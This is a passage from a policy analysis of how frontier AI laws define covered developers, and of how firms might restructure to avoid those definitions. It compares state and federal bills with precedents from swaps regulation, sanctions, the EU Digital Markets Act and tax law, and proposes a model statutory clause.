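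The comparison is somewhat unfair to the proposal. Merger law has to decide whether a transaction is covered, while a spending trigger only has to identify a large spender. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia could not have escaped a $1 billion research threshold by licensing technology from a start-up. The sister companies in the example belong to one owner, and the HSR Act already adds together companies under common control, so Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the technique that lawmakers know best how to stop. BIS likewise dealt with the new subsidiaries of listed companies by writing an ownership rule rather than asking courts to pierce the corporate veil.

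The merger cases are more worrying when the companies in a deal have different owners. Suppose a large AI company gives an independent laboratory $700 million worth of computing in return for non-voting shares, and the laboratory spends $400 million of its own money. The work costs $1.1 billion, but the laboratory could say it spent only $400 million. The large company is covered because of its other research, but the laboratory trains the model and decides how to test it. Veil piercing, consolidation and the integrated enterprise test would all probably fail, because the two companies are separate. A regulator would do better to argue that the laboratory paid for the computing with shares, so the value of those shares counts as part of its spending.

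### How the FRONTIER Act measures spending

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its trigger combines compute, revenue and spending, and it has two tiers for the biggest developers.

| Trigger | Compute for one model | Revenue | AI spending | Period for the money tests | Affiliates' money counts? |
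|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | None | Over $1 billion | Previous year, or planned this year | No |
| California and New York, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | None | Previous calendar year | Yes |
| July FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months | Yes |
| July FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months | Yes |

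A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. For very large developers, the bill also provides for assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

The bill's definition of spending addresses some of the accounting problems by including amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company records them for accounting or tax purposes. A developer therefore can't reduce the figure by spreading a project's cost over ten years in its accounts. The test runs on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would count as large within weeks of passing both money thresholds. It would then have to publish its framework within 90 days or by a year after enactment, whichever is later.

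The three sister companies would gain nothing from splitting here, because each spends $400 million a year, or $1.2 billion in 36 months, and passes the lower spending threshold alone. Counting their spending together matters more in the upper tier. If each spent $1.5 billion a year, or $4.5 billion in 36 months, only the combined $13.5 billion would exceed the $10 billion threshold.

The definition of an affiliate therefore matters, and the July bill's version has a gap. California's law covers companies that control one another directly or through intermediaries, while the July bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent that owns a developer directly isn't its affiliate, and it is unclear whether sister companies with the same direct parent are affiliates of each other. A court would probably resist a reading that exempts the simplest kind of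 corporate group, but the developer's lawyers would certainly argue for it. The bill's definitions section doesn't define control either, so a large company with a big non-voting stake could make the same argument as in California.

Requiring revenue as well as spending gives up one of the main benefits of Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years would be in neither tier if it earned $40 million, and in the lower tier if it earned $4 billion. A company that kept its best model in-house and used it to trade on financial markets, an example from their paper, might dispute whether its trading profits were revenue.

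The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but it could not lower them. Raising the thresholds would protect smaller companies as training gets cheaper. But if developers learned to work just below a threshold, only Congress could lower it, whereas the European Commission can adjust its compute threshold in either direction.

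### The other federal bills

The July bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that, unlike the state laws, this draft required more than $50 million in revenue even for the basic category of frontier developer. A laboratory with no revenue could have trained a model of any size without entering that category. In the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors moved the revenue test to the large tier.

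Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article compares the bill with two rivals: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

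Ball and Ramakrishnan's distinction between a law's trigger and its substance helps in comparing the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, because a law can regulate companies in one and models in the other. The MONITOR Act's central requirement applies to models, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced one. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, so the law would cover the in-house models that cause difficulty in Europe. The regulator could also control a company's conduct as a whole by limiting how fast its capabilities grow and requiring human oversight of its research.

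These powers would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid being covered. A company that barely meets California's definition mainly has to publish documents, but one that barely meets a licensing law's definition could lose months of sales. The studies of merger thresholds found the clearest signs of avoidance among firms with the most to lose from a review, so wording that works well enough in SB 53 might not prevent avoidance under a stronger federal law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors still have time to address this. When they published their outline in November, Beyer said they were seeking experts' comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

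A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would give developers less reason to restructure themselves to escape regulation, because it could seldom stop them from doing anything. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

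The bills also differ in how they would affect a company that falls outside the federal definition. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Depending on the provision's scope, a developer outside the federal law might have faced no frontier AI law. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. To avoid regulation, a developer would then have to fall outside the federal, Californian and New York definitions, and a structure that keeps its revenue low might not reduce its spending.

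## Which definitions resist restructuring

A definition is easy to escape if it depends on something a firm can change at little expense. Legislators can make escape harder in seven main ways. They can count linked companies and deals together, define an activity by its function, set several alternative triggers, ban splitting, write a general anti-avoidance rule, let officials designate firms or deals below the threshold, or make duties continue after a reorganisation. Other areas of law have tried all seven, with mixed results. In one of the clearest failures, banks escaped an American financial rule by deleting a promise from their contracts.

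### How banks escaped the 2013 swaps guidance

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. In 2008 the American insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of swaps that originated in its London office, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate swaps abroad if they had a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce.

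The CFTC then had to decide which foreign affiliates of American banks to cover. Its *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* (2013) based the answer largely on whether the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, reports that almost every contract had such a guarantee at the time, so the test seemed to cover nearly everything.

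The banks removed the guarantees. By mid-2014 the five largest had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, by one derivatives lawyer's estimate. American banks were trading as much as before, but through London affiliates classified as European in the data. Their recorded monthly share of the market in euro interest-rate swaps between dealers therefore fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014.

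The CFTC had tried to prevent this by stating in its guidance that "guarantee" could include other formal arrangements that supported the affiliate, and that substance mattered more than form. But the guidance still required a formal arrangement of some kind, so it did not cover a parent that had promised nothing but might still rescue its London subsidiary to protect its own reputation. Investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed when the guarantees ended, which suggests that many clients still expected the parent to pay. Some clients also had little choice. JP Morgan, for example, told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

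A parent that has guaranteed nothing can legally let its subsidiary fail, so the banks' trade association argued that removing guarantees reduced the risk to the United States and that officials should encourage it. Executives added that European exchanges had been turning American banks away to avoid CFTC rules. American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported that in July 2014 the CFTC asked five banks about removing guarantees. A year later, in a passage quoted by the policy institute IATP, the CFTC wrote that some firms had removed guarantees "in order to fall outside the scope" of certain requirements. The guidance allowed this, so it was avoidance rather than evasion.

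### A repair that covered one rule

In June 2015 the CFTC's chairman proposed a different test, under which the rules would cover a foreign swap dealer if its results appeared in its American parent's consolidated accounts, "whether or not there is an explicit guarantee" (Massad 2015, *Statement of Chairman Timothy G. Massad on Cross Border Margin*). The CFTC adopted that test in May 2016.

To take a subsidiary out of its accounts, a bank would normally have to give up control of it. The bank can't remove it by editing contracts with clients. The test is also easy to apply, since the accounts already exist. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2016), also closed a smaller gap. If an American parent guarantees a foreign affiliate that in turn guarantees a third company's swap, the rule treats the parent as guaranteeing the swap directly.

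Industry groups objected that a parent with no legal obligation had too indirect a link to the subsidiary's losses. Campaigners for tighter regulation worried instead that private partnerships don't have to prepare consolidated accounts and that some entities might stay off the books. Most commenters still preferred an accounting test to a control test because they could tell in advance how the accounting test would apply.

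The fix took nearly three years and covered only margin (the collateral that parties set aside) on swaps that do not pass through a clearing house. When the CFTC proposed the change, Risk.net's *Double standards* explained that the earlier guidance still let unguaranteed affiliates escape the rules for other purposes. The CFTC proposed wider cross-border rules in 2016 but withdrew them in 2020, according to Latham & Watkins' *What to Know About the New CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Regime* (2021).

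In July 2020, the CFTC instead adopted, by three votes to two, rules that narrowed the definition of a guarantee to a right to recover money from the guarantor. The rules also dropped a safeguard against affiliates passing their risk back to the parent through internal swaps. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules* describes the safeguard's replacement, a new category called a "significant risk subsidiary".

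Berkovitz (2020) writes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* that the CFTC expected the category to include "few, if any" companies. The size test applies to each subsidiary separately, so a bank whose subsidiary is nearing the limit can set up another. The majority thought the narrower definition of a guarantee was more workable, partly because it matched the margin rule. But a narrow definition was enough in the margin rule because the accounting test served as a backstop, and the 2020 rules had no equivalent.

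The FTC staff's exclusivity test for licences has the same weakness as the 2013 guidance, because a buyer that also hires the engineers loses little by accepting a non-exclusive licence.

### Adding up companies and looking past labels

An aggregation rule works best against a firm that divides something it still owns. The US Treasury's sanctions cover any company in which sanctioned people together hold at least a 50% stake, and the export-control agency copied that test in its short-lived 50 percent rule. In 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and En+, an energy and metals group of which he owned about 70%. He cut his stake to below 45%, and the Treasury lifted its sanctions on En+ in January 2019. It had also insisted on independent directors and limits on his voting rights, because he could still have controlled the company with a stake below 50%.

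Such a rule would have covered the new subsidiaries that Biren formed after its listing, and it would cover the three sister companies that each spend $400 million on AI research. It requires exporters and buyers to trace owners. It also adds together only what the law already counts. The 2013 swaps guidance, for example, added together affiliates' dealing, but this did little about unguaranteed affiliates, because their swaps with foreign clients generally did not count.

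A functional definition covers whoever directs, funds or benefits from an activity, whatever the contracts call it. American securities law has used one since *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to people with no experience of farming, and offered a separate contract under which an affiliate would tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Supreme Court read the two contracts together and held that the company was selling investments, because buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work.

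A licence and a set of job offers are also separate contracts that achieve more together than apart. The British authority reasoned similarly when it treated Inflection's team as an enterprise, and a functional test in American merger law would probably have covered both the Inflection and Groq deals. But functional tests leave borderline cases uncertain. Nearly eighty years after *Howey*, a federal judge in New York held that Ripple had sold its cryptocurrency as a security to institutions but not to buyers on public exchanges.

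### Alternative triggers

Alternative tests make a definition harder to avoid only if they measure different things. The Inflection deal did not meet Britain's turnover test, but it met the share-of-supply test, so British merger rules still covered it. The EU's main merger tests all measure turnover, so a start-up with low sales meets none of them. The 2023 chip limits had three alternative conditions, but all of them relied on processing power, so the H20 fell outside all three.

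A legal definition is generally harder to avoid when it joins its triggers with "or" rather than "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares two versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second condition would have kept the law up to date as developers learned to do more with less computing. The final version replaced that condition with a cost test, so a model had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the law would have covered fewer models of any given size.

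California's current law and the July FRONTIER Act also apply their heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a financial test, so a developer can escape those duties by failing either one. If California's law covered developers above 10^26 operations with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, it would include a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell. But every added trigger also brings in firms that nobody meant to regulate. A trigger based on performance has a further problem, because a developer usually can't measure what a model can do until it has paid to train it.

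### Bans on splitting

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large digital companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. It presumes that a service qualifies if, among other things, it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could try to get below those numbers by presenting one service as several. Under Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds. If the European Commission suspects splitting, it can demand information from the company, and it can still designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

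Apple argued that its App Store was five services, for iPhones, iPads, Mac computers, watches and televisions, and that only the iPhone version met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds. In July 2026 the EU's General Court rejected this because all five did the same job of connecting users with app makers, according to JURIST's *EU General Court upholds Apple’s gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act* (2026). This reasoning depends on what the services do, so it does not require proof that Apple meant to avoid the rules.

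Apple also divided its operating system into five, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Seeks to Challenge its Designation Under the DMA*. This attempt was more successful. The Commission initially designated only the iPhone's system, because it treated the iPad's as a separate service that fell below the thresholds.

A ban modelled on Article 13 would cover a buyer that acquires a business one subsidiary at a time, or an AI developer that spreads its spending over sister companies. It wouldn't have covered the Groq deal, which was not one purchase split into several, or Windsurf, where the two buyers were unrelated. Under the article's wording, it also matters why the company divided its services, so in a close case the Commission would need evidence of motive. Honest companies may therefore have to explain ordinary reorganisations.

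### General anti-avoidance rules and the offence of structuring

Tax law has the longest experience with general anti-avoidance rules. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, applies if a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Before applying the rule, the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel agreed with the tax authority about a scheme that rewarded employees in gold. The double reasonableness test and the panel protect taxpayers from officials who simply dislike a clever plan, but they also limit the rule to extreme cases.

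A tax authority that disregards an arrangement can work out the tax that would otherwise have been due. Merger authorities have a harder task because they must determine what the parties really bought, as they would in applying Rule 801.90 to the Groq deal. Export controls present the same difficulty. Nvidia clearly made the H20 to stay within the export limits, but the H20 really was a weaker chip, so the agency had no stronger chip to apply those limits to.

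A rule can avoid questions of motive by comparing effects. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, propose this for another part of Article 13, which stops gatekeepers from circumventing their duties. They would ask whether the suspicious practice has a market effect equivalent to the outcome the duty is meant to produce or prevent. In Groq's case, an authority would compare Nvidia's position after the deal with its position after an ordinary purchase. Franck and Peitz accept that the method has limits when a company redesigns its whole business model, because the authority would then be making new law rather than protecting existing law.

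The United States went further with cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a sum to prevent the report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew this was illegal. Within months, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

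The offence became easier to prove, but it also caught people who had committed no other crime. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general examined a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money. Among the cases with enough evidence to determine the source of the money, about nine in ten involved legally earned funds. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A similar offence in merger law could cover parties who moved part of a purchase price into a founder's salary to stay below the filing threshold. It would also make lawyers afraid to advise on any deal near the threshold.

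### Designation, lasting duties and notice

If a definition misses something, officials with a power to designate can add it. The European Commission did this with the iPad's operating system in April 2024, almost eight months after Apple had kept it out by treating it as separate from the iPhone's. The Commission can also designate an AI model below 10^25 FLOP, and several EU countries can call in mergers that are too small to require notification. A call-in power would have helped with Microsoft's Inflection deal in Europe, but not in the United States, where the deal didn't fit the definition of a merger available to officials.

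Designation usually comes after the event and depends on officials being willing to act. Companies also need to know how to contest it. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* criticizes the court for deferring to the Commission without making clear what evidence would rebut its reasoning.

Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act keeps some bank holding companies under Federal Reserve supervision even if they give up their banks. It applies to those that had at least $50 billion in assets in 2010 and had taken government capital. Bankers called it the Hotel California provision, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. The investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies in September 2008, which gave them firmer access to the Fed's emergency support. Congress did not want such firms to take the help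 and then drop their banks to escape supervision.

Neither Goldman Sachs nor Morgan Stanley has left, though both have other reasons to stay. The provision allows firms to appeal to a council of regulators, which agreed to release Zions, a regional bank in Utah, in 2018 when it merged its holding company into the bank itself. Without such an appeal, a lasting duty would burden firms that have really become smaller or safer.

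An AI law could make duties pass with the model, as the first version of New York's law did, but it should also bind a company that takes a non-exclusive licence to the model and hires the team. The company left behind would keep its duties until the regulator released it.

A lighter alternative is to require large AI companies to tell the authorities, within days, whenever they pay for a significant licence and hire a team from the same company. The CMA would then not have had to spot the Inflection deal itself. The Digital Markets Act already makes gatekeepers report planned deals in the digital sector whatever their size, but only if they count as mergers. A duty to report licences and team hires would have covered Inflection, Groq and Google's part of Windsurf. It would not have let anyone block those deals, and it would add some paperwork, which large AI companies can easily afford.

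### The techniques against the main cases

The marks below assume that the relevant law had included a well-drafted version of each technique from the start.

| Technique | Licence and hire (Inflection, Groq) | Minority stake (Scale AI) | Divided company (Windsurf) | Redesigned chip (H20) | New subsidiary (Biren) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Arguable | Caught |
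| Functional definition | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Caught |
| Alternative triggers | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Caught |
| Ban on splitting | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| General anti-avoidance rule | Arguable | Arguable | Missed | Arguable | Arguable |
| Designation or call-in | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Caught |
| Lasting duties and notice | Caught | Arguable | Caught | Missed | Arguable |

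The new subsidiary is the easiest case because the divided business still has one owner. A general anti-avoidance rule is less certain to cover it than aggregation is, since a company can have ordinary reasons to form a subsidiary. Restrictions that follow a listed company's business would cover a subsidiary that took over existing work, but perhaps not one that started new work.

It is unclear whether Meta's deal with Scale AI falls under almost all of the definitions. Meta's stake gave it a large share of the profits, but whether it also gave Meta influence depends on contracts that are not public. Whether the deal would require notice depends on whether Scale's founder and a few colleagues count as a team. Aggregation makes no difference, because the shares reportedly carry no votes and Meta bought them in one deal.

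To apply to Windsurf, a functional test would have to treat about 40 of its 250 people as part of a business. It could if they were developing Windsurf's next product. An anti-avoidance rule would probably fail because both buyers had good commercial reasons for taking different parts of the company.

For the H20, a limit on the total processing power sold to one customer would have covered large orders but not small ones. A functional limit, such as a ban on chips suited to training or running advanced models, might have covered the H20 from the start, but Nvidia would have had to guess where the limit was. The US government eventually required a licence for the H20, so designation is rated "caught", though it took effect late.

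No technique covers every case. Among those that don't depend on an official intervening, functional definitions and notice requirements work best on licence-and-hire deals. They also work well together. Notice requirements can use simple numerical thresholds, because companies whose deals meet them only have to file a short form, and the functional test then decides the few cases that matter.

### Uncertainty, discretion and small developers

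Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles cost more to enforce. They recommend basing the safety duties of frontier AI developers on principles at first, under close supervision, and moving towards rules over time.

The recommendation assumes that frontier developers can handle uncertainty. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but much less so for a ten-person company that has to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law applies to it. A legislature can reduce this burden by combining a broad definition with a clear exemption, such as for any developer whose compute and revenue are both below set limits. The exemption would need an aggregation rule that counts affiliates' compute and revenue, because large companies could otherwise try to qualify by dividing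 theirs among affiliates.

Functional definitions pose a particular problem for open-source developers. A developer that publishes a model can't control who improves it, and a law that covers anyone who contributes to a dangerous model could make the original developer responsible for strangers' work. Designation can also affect open-source developers, since the EU's criteria include the number of users and a free model can attract many.

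Official discretion can also weaken a law. The CFTC narrowed its swaps rules in 2020 by a single vote, without a new act of Congress. A company that dislikes a broad standard can lobby the agency that interprets it. Levinson counted more than 300 meetings between the CFTC and the five largest banks while the agency was writing its rules. Companies can plan around a fixed statutory definition more easily, but it is harder to undo without attracting attention.

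Kazimirov suggests two ways to treat a licence-and-hire deal as an acquisition. An authority could call it a sale of substantially all the company's assets, counting the engineers as assets, or adapt the de facto merger doctrine, which lets courts treat a deal as a merger even if the parties called it something else. The most difficult objection is that engineers are not property, and a law that made them wait for clearance before starting a new job would penalise them for their employers' choices. Such a law could also make start-ups less attractive places to work.

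For that reason, any duty to give notice should fall on the companies. Giving notice after the hiring avoids delaying anyone, but it lets the deal go ahead first. An authority could still act on the licence, the payments to investors or the conditions under which the new employer uses the technology.

### What to put in the statute

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends that legislatures consider combining a fixed definition with an open-ended one, so that the statute contains a general definition and a regulator adds the technical detail. A statute has more democratic legitimacy than a regulation and is harder to challenge in court. A regulator usually has more expertise than a legislature and can update a number faster, although the ordinary American procedure of notice and public comment still takes several months to several years.

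The institute cites the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s as an example of what can go wrong. The rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The regulator needed the power to change the measure as well as the limit.

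American courts now defer less to agencies, so Congress would have to give that power explicitly. As a comparison, the institute cites the Energy Department's definition of a "small electric motor", which a court upheld in 2011 by deferring to the department's reading of an unclear law. The department could no longer rely on that argument. A very broad grant of power is also legally risky, because the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of agencies that decide major questions without clear instructions.

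The statute should therefore contain the features that resist restructuring, which are coverage of affiliates and joint projects, functional tests, and a statement of the law's aim. The regulator can set the amounts, fractions and periods, and replace a measure that no longer serves that aim. This also makes it harder to repeat what the CFTC did in 2020, because a future regulator could adjust a fraction but not drop a whole category.

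### A model clause

The following clause uses these ideas to define who counts as an AI developer. A "covered model" is one above the law's compute threshold.

> A developer of a covered model is any person who, alone or with affiliates:
>
> (a) directs the model's training or carries out a substantial part of it;
>
> (b) supplies a substantial part of the computing in return for shares in another developer or rights in the model; or
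>
> (c) obtains rights in the model and, within twelve months before or after doing so, employs or engages at least a third of the technical staff who trained it, or most of those who led the training.
>
> All computing used to train the model counts, whoever used it. The regulator may by rule define "substantial" and change the fraction and period in (c).

Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using a technical staff of 90, five of whom lead the work. A much larger company that has never trained a model of that size then pays $600 million for a non-exclusive licence to the model and hires 60 of the 90. Under SB 53, only the laboratory is the developer. Under (c), the larger company also becomes a developer, because it has rights in the model and two-thirds of the team. The laboratory keeps its duties under (a), and the larger company now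 shares them.

The giant's lawyers would look for ways to avoid the definition. If the giant hired 29 people, or 32%, it would stay below one third but would still be a developer if the 29 included three of the five leaders. If it left the engineers on the laboratory's payroll and rented their services, "engages" would cover them. If it hired through a subsidiary, "with affiliates" would cover that too. It could wait thirteen months between the licence and the hiring, but the licensed model would probably be out of date by then.

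The giant could also hire the whole team without taking a licence. It would then fall outside (c), as it should, because it would have no rights in the model. If the team trained a new covered model for it, the giant would be a developer under (a).

The clause doesn't cover an ordinary customer that licenses the model and hires nobody. Nor does it cover a hospital that briefly fine-tunes the model, provided the regulator defines "substantial" sensibly. A cloud company that rents out computing at normal prices is also exempt, but one that accepts shares as payment is covered. That would include the investor in a low-revenue laboratory whose status is uncertain in California. Covering these deals might make cloud companies less willing to finance laboratories, so the regulator should let one developer carry out the safety work for all the companies involved.

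Open-source developers would need an exception. If one firm publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and a stranger adds another 5 × 10^25, the first firm has carried out a substantial part of the training without knowing that the total passed 10^26. The law should exempt a firm that published its model openly and had no agreement with whoever continued the training. The exemption should not apply to a firm that continues training its own published model.

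The clause would have covered Microsoft after the Inflection deal only if Inflection's model had exceeded the compute threshold. It would not have covered Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips and had no model to license. To examine that deal, an authority would still need a notice rule or a broader definition in merger law.
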